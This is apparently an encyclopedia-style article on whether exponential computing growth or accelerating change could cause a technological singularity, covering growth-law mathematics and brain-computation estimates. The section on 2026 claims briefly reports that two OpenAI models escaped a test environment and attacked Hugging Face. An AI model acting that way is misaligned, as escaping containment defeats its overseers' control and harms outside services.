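# Exponential computing growth and accelerating change as explanations for a technological singularity

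## Two explanations for a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. Most writers who expect one connect it with machines that surpass human intelligence, and they give two main explanations for it. The first is that the computing power that people can buy grows exponentially and will eventually be enough for machines to match and then surpass the human mind. The second is that change of every kind has been accelerating throughout history, with computers only the latest case, and that this trend is heading toward a singularity. Supporters often present the two explanations together, although either could be true without the other.

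### Origins of the term

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no ordinary value, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. The earliest known use of the word for technological progress is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for his colleague. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. He did not say when they had talked or which of them chose the word. In his account of the conversation, he did not mention machine intelligence or give a cause for the acceleration.

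The statistician I. J. Good offered a possible cause seven years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. His argument does not rest on any trend in computer hardware. He expected the designers to need a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

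Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the term popular, first in a 1983 magazine column and then in a talk at a NASA symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the written version of the talk, lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. All four depend on better computer hardware, the biological one indirectly. Vinge called accelerating progress the central feature of the twentieth century and said the coming creation of superhuman intelligence was the precise cause of the change ahead. He wrote that he would be surprised if that intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years from now. The singularity in this sense is a limit on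 foresight, because people cannot model what minds greater than their own will do.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave two later dates in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and repeated them in 2024. AI would reach human level around 2029, and the singularity would follow around 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes the forecast as humans and computers essentially having merged by 2045. Kurzweil's singularity would thus come much later than the first machine as capable as a person, and it includes a change in human beings themselves, which Vinge treated as only one of several possible routes.

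### Computing power and accelerating change as separate claims

Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales help to distinguish the two explanations. A quantity's growth rate is the fraction by which it rises in a given period. A town that goes from 1,000 to 1,100 people in a year has grown by 10 percent. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, which at 10 percent a year is a little over seven years. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant, whether it is a month or a century. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, while growth with a shrinking doubling time appears as a curve that bends upward.

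Two more measures of computing are price-performance and training compute. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. If a $1,000 machine performs 10 billion calculations per second, and a later machine at the same real price performs 20 billion, price-performance has doubled. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 calculations per second will perform 10^24 calculations in a million seconds (about twelve days). A company can raise its training compute by spending more, even if price-performance doesn't change, so the two can grow at very different rates.

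The computing-power explanation depends on a steady growth rate and a threshold. Suppose that matching a human mind takes 1,000 times as much computation as a given budget buys today, and that price-performance doubles every two years, the pace that Moore's law gives for the number of transistors on a chip. Ten doublings multiply the amount of computation by 1,024, so the same budget would buy enough in about twenty years. The growth rate stays constant in this example, and the break comes from the change in what machines can do once they cross the threshold. The forecast therefore also assumes that a shortage of computation is the main thing holding machines back. Someone who thinks, as Good did, that designers must first understand more about thought has reason to doubt dates calculated this way.

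The accelerating-change explanation holds that the growth rate itself rises, or that the gaps between comparable changes shrink, across technology and history generally. The idea is older than the electronic computer. In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated". This explanation does not require a particular threshold. If doubling times shrink quickly enough, the curve approaches infinity at a finite date, which is close to what mathematicians mean by a singularity.

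Ordinary exponential growth can also look like acceleration, which causes much confusion. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every decade gains 100 in the first decade, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. The gains keep growing, but the growth rate stays at about 7 percent a year. If growing gains were enough, a savings account at fixed interest would count as accelerating change. The accelerating-change explanation therefore differs from the exponential-growth explanation only if growth rates rise.

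The computing-power explanation would gain support if the price-performance of computing kept doubling at regular intervals for decades and AI abilities improved as computation increased. If the doubling time lengthened, the predicted date of the singularity would be later. The explanation's main premise would be less plausible if machines matched the best estimates of a human brain's computing power but still fell well short of human ability.

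Evidence for accelerating change has to come from many independent data series. If change is accelerating, doubling times for population and economic output should get shorter over the centuries, and major inventions should come closer together. A constant doubling time for computer chips, however short, does not support this explanation. Even a shrinking doubling time in computing would be weak support, since one industry can speed up while others slow down. Faster growth of the world economy before 1900, in turn, has no bearing on how much computation a mind requires.

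### Good's feedback loop and the three schools

Kurzweil holds both explanations. He bases his 2045 date for the singularity on an estimate of how much computation the world will produce each year. He treats the growth of computing as one case of a general "law of accelerating returns", under which the rate of progress in evolving systems itself grows exponentially. Either explanation could still be false without the other being false. For example, chips could keep improving even if the general law were false, so their steady improvement would not establish the law.

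Good's feedback loop is a third idea, in which machines that can do research speed up their own improvement. Suppose that human researchers need two years to double the ability of their machines, and that the improved machines then take over the research and work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. This acceleration depends on how hard each improvement is. If each doubling requires twice as much work as the one before, the machines' extra speed only offsets the added difficulty, and the doubling time stays at two years.

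The loop can also run through different parts of the industry. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research group Forethought, describes one explosion that needs only better software, a second that also needs better chip technology, and a third that needs more chip production as well. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first, where the main delay is the time needed to train a new model. It expects chip production to come last, because the factories have to be built first. A software explosion could therefore begin while hardware was still growing steadily, and a chart of computing power would not show it coming.

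Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that people were conflating separate ideas about the singularity. He sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
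| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds smarter than any human can improve intelligence further, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

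Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that nobody can predict what happens after such AI arrives, while the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that the forecast greatly underestimates the speed of progress, because progress would no longer depend on the speed of human brains.

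This objection weakens Kurzweil's 2045 forecast more than his 2029 forecast. The earlier forecast depends on the trend holding only until machines reach human level, but the later one depends on it keeping a predictable shape for another sixteen years, while machines are able to join in the research. Yudkowsky's scheme also puts both of this section's explanations into one school, Accelerating Change. That school's core claim is about the pace of change in general, whereas its strong claim, that change follows smooth curves that cross known thresholds, is much closer to the argument from computing power. Yudkowsky mistakenly credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity", but Ulam's article came out 25 years before Vinge's magazine column.

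### Claims in 2026 that the singularity has begun

People had used the word about the future for decades, but in 2026 several technology leaders began to use it about the present. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects some of these statements, beginning with Elon Musk's in January, "we have entered the singularity". In July OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison wrote to the payment company's investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", though they also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

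These speakers did not all mean the same thing. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained Altman's threshold as the point where the technology can improve itself, which is close to Good's idea. The claim was premature by that standard. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that in August people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, although AI was already taking over some of the work.

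Stripe's evidence was commercial. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's Atlas service more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year, and the median new business was earning 50 percent more than its counterpart in the 2025 group had at the same stage. These increases are striking, but they cover one company's customers over less than a year, and the accelerating-change explanation needs a far broader and longer record.

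Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on October 17 that "the singularity is here" and that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years. The speech, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), gave examples that included AI work on famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Clark also said that research productivity had been falling in most countries for half a century while the number of researchers grew. That decline fits poorly with a long, smooth acceleration through history. Clark claims that AI has started to reverse the slowdown, so evidence for this claim has to show that the trend changed in the last few years.

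Others in the industry were more guarded. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", according to Axios. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, which the models in the Hugging Face attack did not do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, doubted that anyone would ever be able to point to a single moment, because intelligence has many dimensions and AI has advanced much further on some than on others.

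Altman has described the singularity both as under way and as still to come. Altman wrote in the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026, Altman claimed that the singularity was already here, but then said on another podcast, released on December 6, that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that the term has no agreed measurable threshold, so no measurement could settle which of the last two statements was right.

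In the July interview, Altman also called the whole transition "one crazy exponential" and denied that it had a single decisive tipping point. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a longer version of this point from the 2025 essay, that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. Taken literally, this means that the doubling time is constant and the curve has the same shape from every point along it, so nothing in the curve itself marks 2026 as the start of anything. If a singularity did begin that year, either AI crossed some threshold while growth stayed steady, or the growth rate increased. In the first case, the people who announce the singularity need to name the threshold. In the second, the curve is no longer a plain exponential, and doubling times should be measurably shorter than they were a few years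 ago.

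## Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

A growth law is a differential equation that relates how fast a quantity grows to its current size. Writing growth this way makes the difference between steady and accelerating growth precise. In the table below, A is the quantity, A₀ its starting value, t the time and dA/dt the rate at which A grows. The constant k sets the pace of growth, K is the upper limit of A, t₀ is the time at which A reaches half of K, and log is the natural logarithm.

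| Growth | Equation | Solution | Doubling time | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | A = A₀e^(kt) | Constant | Finite at every date |
| Double-exponential (A₀ above 1) | dA/dt = kA log A | A = A₀^(e^(kt)) | Shrinks toward zero | Finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = kA^r, with r above 1 | A = A₀/(1 - kA₀t) when r = 2 | Shrinks to zero by date T | Infinite at date T |
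| Logistic | dA/dt = kA(1 - A/K) | A = K/(1 + e^(-k(t - t₀))) | Lengthens until doubling stops | Levels off at K |

### Why an exponential has no knee

A quantity that grows exponentially at rate k has a constant doubling time of about 0.69/k. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten discussed the case of computers in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Under a common version of Moore's law, computing capacity doubles every 18 months, or grows by about 60 percent a year. In fifty years it would double 33 times, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. Another fifty years would multiply the total by ten billion again, but it would still be finite. Felten noted that a literal singularity requires a doubling time that shrinks to zero. Steady growth in computing power therefore cannot produce one by itself, however short its doubling time.

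On ordinary axes, an exponential looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot up. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, called this bend the "knee of the curve" and wrote that technology was beginning to reach it. But the bend depends on how the chart is drawn. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, a ten-year chart tops out at 1,024 and the curve seems to turn upward around year 7. A twenty-year chart tops out at about a million, so the first ten years look flat and the turn seems to come around year 17. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made the same point in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), noting that the bend disappears on a logarithmic scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, that if the near-vertical stretch is the singularity,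 then it is always happening about now, and someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have found it in 1800.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, largely agreed about the mathematics. He granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere and wrote that he had never meant a point of infinity, but rather something like the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past. He located the break in the consequences of growth. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas three doublings from 10 million nodes changed the world. *The Six Epochs* illustrates the same idea with a parable in which lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of a lake, and seven doublings later cover all of it. The pads multiply at the same rate throughout,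 so it is the size of the lake that makes the change dramatic. The lake plays the same part as the threshold in the computing-power explanation.

### Exponentials that level off

The logistic equation describes growth that slows as it approaches a ceiling. It multiplies the exponential growth rate by the factor (1 - A/K), where A is the current size and K is the ceiling. While A is a tiny fraction of K, the factor is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As A nears K, the factor falls to zero and growth stops. Growth in anything physical must slow eventually. Sandberg (2009) pointed out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even a civilization spreading through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. Knowledge has no such obvious limit, but if the number of useful facts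 about nature is finite, knowledge would follow a logistic curve, and the "singularity" would be its midpoint, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.

Modis calculated how soon an observer could tell that growth is logistic rather than exponential. When a logistic process has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 1 percent higher, a gap far too small to see. The exponential is 15 percent higher at 13 percent of the ceiling and twice as high at the halfway mark. In Modis's data on cumulative US oil production, an exponential fits about as well as a logistic curve from 1859 to 1951, so an observer could not have identified the ceiling from those nine decades of records.

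Modis went further and argued that no technology has enough growth left for a singularity. He placed the "knee" at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling for US oil, transistors per chip and world population, which leaves room for at most a 14-fold increase. The chip estimate is circular because he constrained the fitted curve to level off by the late 2020s and then used that curve to calculate the remaining growth. Data that still fit an exponential well show that any ceiling is several times higher than the present level, but not whether it is ten times higher or a trillion times higher.

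### Growth that reaches infinity

Economists usually describe growth faster or slower than exponential by making the rate at which a quantity A increases proportional to A raised to a power r. When A is a capability that feeds into its own improvement, r measures the returns to research. If r is 0, A grows linearly. If r is 1/2, A grows with the square of time. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, and if r is greater than 1, it grows hyperbolically.

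The case r = 2 shows how a quantity can become infinite at a finite date. Its relative growth rate is kA, so when the quantity doubles, its growth rate doubles too. The doubling time always equals half the time left before T. A quantity that is a hundred years from T doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and so on, doubling infinitely many times within the century. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960.

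Any exponent r above 1 makes the solution reach infinity in finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec solved the equation for exponents above 1 in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), with k and the starting value both set to 1. His solutions reach infinity at t = 1 when r is 2, at t = 10 when r is 1.1 and at t = 100 when r is 1.01. As r approaches 1, the time needed to reach infinity grows without limit and the curve approaches the ordinary exponential. In practice, the difference between the two curves can stay slight for a very long time. At t = 10 the exponential has grown 22,000-fold, and the curve with r = 1.01 is only about 70 percent higher.

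In their model of AI and growth, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones write the exponent as 1 + φ and get an explosion only if φ is above zero. They call growth to infinity at a finite date a Type II growth explosion. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, contrasts it with a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date. Double-exponential growth is Type I. Its equation, dA/dt = kA log A, means that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If log A doubles every decade, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches 100 after one decade, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

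### The blow-up condition

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August, set out a general rule for which growth laws reach infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from the equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. At height A the quantity rises at speed f(A), so it climbs a small step dA in a time of dA/f(A). The time for the whole climb is the sum of all these small times:

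T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The quantity becomes infinite at that date if this integral converges, meaning that it adds up to a finite number, and never becomes infinite if the integral diverges. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition. The function f must also stay above zero as the quantity grows, because growth stops at any value where f reaches zero, as at the ceiling of a logistic curve.

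With k = 1 and A starting at 10, each tenfold increase under dA/dt = A takes 2.3 units of time, so infinitely many of them take forever. Under dA/dt = A log A, successive tenfold increases take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and so on. These times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. Under dA/dt = A², the increases take 0.09, 0.009, 0.0009 and so on, which add up to exactly 0.1.

Ord's table lists the results of applying the condition to a range of growth laws, some of which are shown here. The solutions give only the general shape of each curve.

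| f(A) | Shape of A(t) | Infinite at a finite date T? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A log A · log log A | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
| A log A · (log log A)² | e^(e^(1/(T - t))) | Yes |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(T - t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(T - t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(T - t) | Yes |
| e^A | -log(T - t) | Yes |

The boundary between growth that stays finite and growth that becomes infinite in finite time lies between dA/dt = A and dA/dt = A^1.001. Double-exponential growth, where dA/dt = A ln A, stays finite, but squaring the logarithm produces a singularity. Economists' usual equation, with its single exponent r, leaves out these intermediate cases. All superexponential growth in that equation is hyperbolic, so a rising growth rate looks like proof of a coming singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent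 in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This growth is superexponential, but it is slower in the long run than double-exponential growth and never becomes infinite.

The blow-up condition also depends on f at every level of A, however high, while any record covers a limited range. If doubling A has more than doubled the speed of growth so far, Ord counts that as some evidence for an explosion, but f could flatten at higher levels. Weak returns now could also be followed by strong ones later. His equation treats improvement as continuous. Ord shows that if improvement comes in separate rounds, reaching infinity in finite time also requires the time per round to shrink toward zero.

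### Kurzweil's case for A log A

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, works through several equations for the growth of "world knowledge" about building computers and notes that any power above 1 leads to a singularity. Kurzweil rejected the equations with a singularity and chose a double exponential because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy. He also thought the data already showed a double exponential, with computer power doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005.

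Kurzweil based the logarithm on a network effect. When a network such as the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double. He took the value to each of n users to be proportional to log n, which makes the total value proportional to n log n. He regarded the better-known estimate of n², by Ethernet inventor Bob Metcalfe, as too high. Ord considers n log n growth plausible for AI research too, if each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. He adds that duplicated work or increasingly scarce ideas could easily make growth slower than this.

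Kurzweil also derived double-exponential growth another way, by assuming that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by the resources society spends on computing, and that those resources grow exponentially and independently. Sandberg asked why resources would not respond to the growth of knowledge, since more knowledge presumably makes an economy richer. If resources grew as even a small power of knowledge, the total exponent would exceed 1 and growth would again reach a singularity. This derivation therefore yields a double exponential only by leaving out a feedback that the rest of Kurzweil's theory suggests.

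The argument from finite resources against hyperbolic growth is weaker than it seems, because it also rules out indefinite double-exponential growth. A double exponential doesn't become infinite at a particular date, as a hyperbolic curve does, but it still eventually outgrows any finite stock of matter and energy. Finite resources therefore give no reason to prefer one curve over the other for the years before that limit is reached.

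### Three curves from the same start

It is hard to choose between these laws from data. For example, three quantities can all start at 2 and reach 4 after two years. After t years, the exponential is 2 × 2^(t/2), the double exponential is 2^(2^(t/2)) and the hyperbola is 2/(1 - t/4).

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
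| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | Infinite |

During the first two years, the exponential is at most about 6 percent above the hyperbola, and the double exponential and the hyperbola differ by at most 0.3 percent. Few measurements of technology or the economy are accurate enough to detect a difference that small. After four years, the double exponential has reached 16 and the hyperbola has no finite value.

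Growth rates separate the curves somewhat better than levels do. The exponential grows at a constant 35 percent a year, while over the first two years the hyperbola's rate rises from 25 to 50 percent and the double exponential's from 24 to 48 percent. Someone with good data could therefore rule out the exponential after a single doubling, but could not tell which of the other two was correct. The choice between those two matters far more than small errors in the data. If the reading at year 2 were 3.8 instead of 4, a hyperbola through the points would become infinite at about year 4.2 instead of year 4, but a double exponential through the same points would never become infinite.

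A longer record makes it easier to distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth using two simple graphs. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, derives both graphs from the solutions of the equations. The logarithm of an exponential is a rising straight line, while the reciprocal (1 divided by the value) of a hyperbola with r = 2 is a falling one. In the example, the hyperbola's reciprocals in years 0 to 4 are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, reaching zero when the quantity becomes infinite. Other exponents require a different power of A, and a double exponential becomes a straight line only after taking the logarithm twice.

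The reciprocal graph also corrects a common misreading. A hyperbola on ordinary axes looks like long stagnation followed by a sudden take-off, and people often look for a separate cause for each part. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, shows that the take-off disappears on a reciprocal or logarithmic scale, and even on ordinary axes once the chart zooms in on the supposed turning point. Nielsen also plots the growth rate against the quantity itself, which gives a level line for an exponential and a rising line for a hyperbola, again with no break. But the reciprocal graph squeezes large values together near zero, so a recent slowdown can be hard to see unless the chart enlarges that part.

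### The choice of scale

These tests assume that everyone agrees on what to measure. Ord uses chess to show why the choice of measure matters. Players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If chess programs gain the same number of Elo points every year, their progress is linear on the Elo scale and exponential on the strength scale. In science, Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of the total investment in research. If investment grew exponentially, first-rate findings would then arrive at a constant rate, while lesser findings might increase as fast as the investment. Whether science is accelerating therefore depends on which findings one counts.

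Taking the logarithm of a quantity does not remove a true singularity. If the quantity becomes infinite at date T, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm grows without bound whenever the quantity does. But whether growth counts as exponential or superexponential does depend on the scale, since the logarithm of a double exponential is a plain exponential.

Other changes of scale can make a singularity vanish. Suppose that a machine's error rate falls in a straight line from 10 percent to zero over ten years. The average number of tasks per error is 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine years and infinite after ten. This growth is exactly hyperbolic, but at year 10 the machine only stops making mistakes on one set of tasks. Ord compares such cases to the coordinate singularities of physics, which come from the way physicists measure a system. The best-known one is at the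 event horizon of a black hole, where the original 1916 equations gave an infinity that different coordinates remove. He puts time horizons, which measure AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in the same category.

### What a singularity in a model can show

People use hyperbolic models because a curve can fit well over part of its range, and few of them expect anything real to become infinite. Ord notes that if capability leveled off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a hyperbola might describe most of the climb better than an exponential, even if only for a short time. Sandberg responds to economists who reject any model in which knowledge becomes infinite by pointing out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as marks of where the theories stop applying. He thinks a growth model's plausibility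 depends much more on how well it fits the past and present than on its behavior at T.

A well-fitting hyperbola supports the prediction that the current pattern of growth will end before T. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted such curves to population and economic data, wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The equation does not specify the transition, which could be a collapse, a gentle leveling off or a switch to steady exponential growth at a much higher rate. Sandberg also warns that people who expect a singularity are more likely to fit equations that have one.

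Explosive growth in one quantity also does not have to spread to others. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose ability at mental tasks becomes infinite while some physical tasks remain essential and hard to improve. Those physical tasks then limit output, which may hardly grow. They point out that computers became about 10^11 times faster between the 1940s and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

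The absence of a mathematical singularity is equally limited evidence against a technological one. AI researcher Paul Christiano commented on Felten's article that most people would count a large enough rise in economic growth rates as a singularity, even though output would stay finite. Even a constant speed-up could be enough. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, progress would remain exponential, but each year would bring what used to take a decade.

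## The argument from computing power

The argument from computing power has four premises:

1. The computation that a dollar buys has grown exponentially through several technologies and will go on doing so.
2. The brain's processing amounts to some number of calculations per second.
3. Once hardware matches that number, human-level machine intelligence will follow soon.
4. Growth will continue past that point and produce a singularity.

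Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known versions of this argument. Each plotted computing power per dollar over time and projected when it would reach the level of the human brain.

### Computing per dollar since 1900

Moore's law concerns transistors on a chip, so it does not apply before the first integrated circuits of about 1958. To cover a longer period, Moravec and Kurzweil measured how much calculation $1,000 bought on any kind of machine. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured computation in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Between 1900 and 1940, mechanical and electromechanical calculators became a thousand times faster than hand calculation. Between 1940 and 1980, the computation available at a given cost grew a millionfold. These figures imply a doubling time of four years in the first period and two in the second.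 Moravec estimated that the doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 famous calculators and computers and found the same upward bend. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He based his double exponential on their shrinking doubling time, which fell from three years in the period before 1950 to one year by 2001. The formula he fitted to them gives a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2049. His forecasts therefore assume that the doubling time will keep shrinking, which is a stronger assumption than steady exponential growth.

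Critics object that any single technology follows a logistic curve and eventually levels off. Kurzweil agrees, and predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. But he argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, so successive S-shaped curves together form one continuing exponential. He counted at least four such shifts in the history of computing and expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

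Moravec found a similar pattern within chip-making. In the mid-1970s the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometers across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that shaped them, and experienced engineers warned that progress was almost over. Progress sped up instead, because laboratories had been working on solutions for years and companies paid to develop them once the need became urgent. A similar warning appeared in 1996, when factories cost nearly a billion dollars each and details were down to 0.1 micrometers.

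This history is a good reason to doubt that the limits of one technology will end growth in computing, but it is weak evidence of how fast that growth will be. Suppose each technology improves price-performance a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, before it levels off. The average doubling time is then two years if a new technology takes over every 20 years, and four years if one takes over every 40. Four past transitions are too few to show that the next will come after a similar interval.

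Kurzweil's own candidate, three-dimensional chips, was slow to come into wide use. He maintained that they were already in common use in 2009, as he had predicted. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, called them a niche product and cited a market survey that expected them to make up only about 6 percent of the non-memory chip market by 2015.

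Kurzweil's curve also changes units in 2000. From then on, the projection counts the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he expected to cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. He estimated that this difference was equivalent to about six years of progress.

### How much computation a brain performs

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its function unusually well and had written robot vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec's calculation has three steps:

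- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step is the weakest, since it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work per cubic centimeter as the retina. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

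Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, making it equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS machine. That is one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, yet Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, and a brain estimate ten times higher would have fitted just as well with a fraction of one in 300.

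Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Four years later, *The Singularity Is Near* gave a range of 10^16 to 10^19. The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) followed the electrical and chemical processing in a neuron step by step and compared it with a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition. He estimated about 10^21 and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

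| Estimate | Method | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits | 10^12 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections multiplied by signaling rate | 2 × 10^16 |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Processing inside and between neurons | About 10^21 |

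The estimates differ by a factor of a billion, largely because they are counts of different things. Moravec's figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. Kurzweil counted every connection but assumed that most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep the cell alive. Dettmers treated much more of that complexity as computation. Choosing between the estimates requires knowing how much of the brain's detail matters for thought, which can't be worked out by arithmetic.

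Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. This is true if doubling times are short. A thousandfold error is ten doublings, which take ten years if price-performance doubles every year. If it doubles every two years, the same error moves the date by twenty years, and the gap between Moravec's 1998 figure and Dettmers's corresponds to more than forty-five years.

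### Whether intelligence follows from hardware

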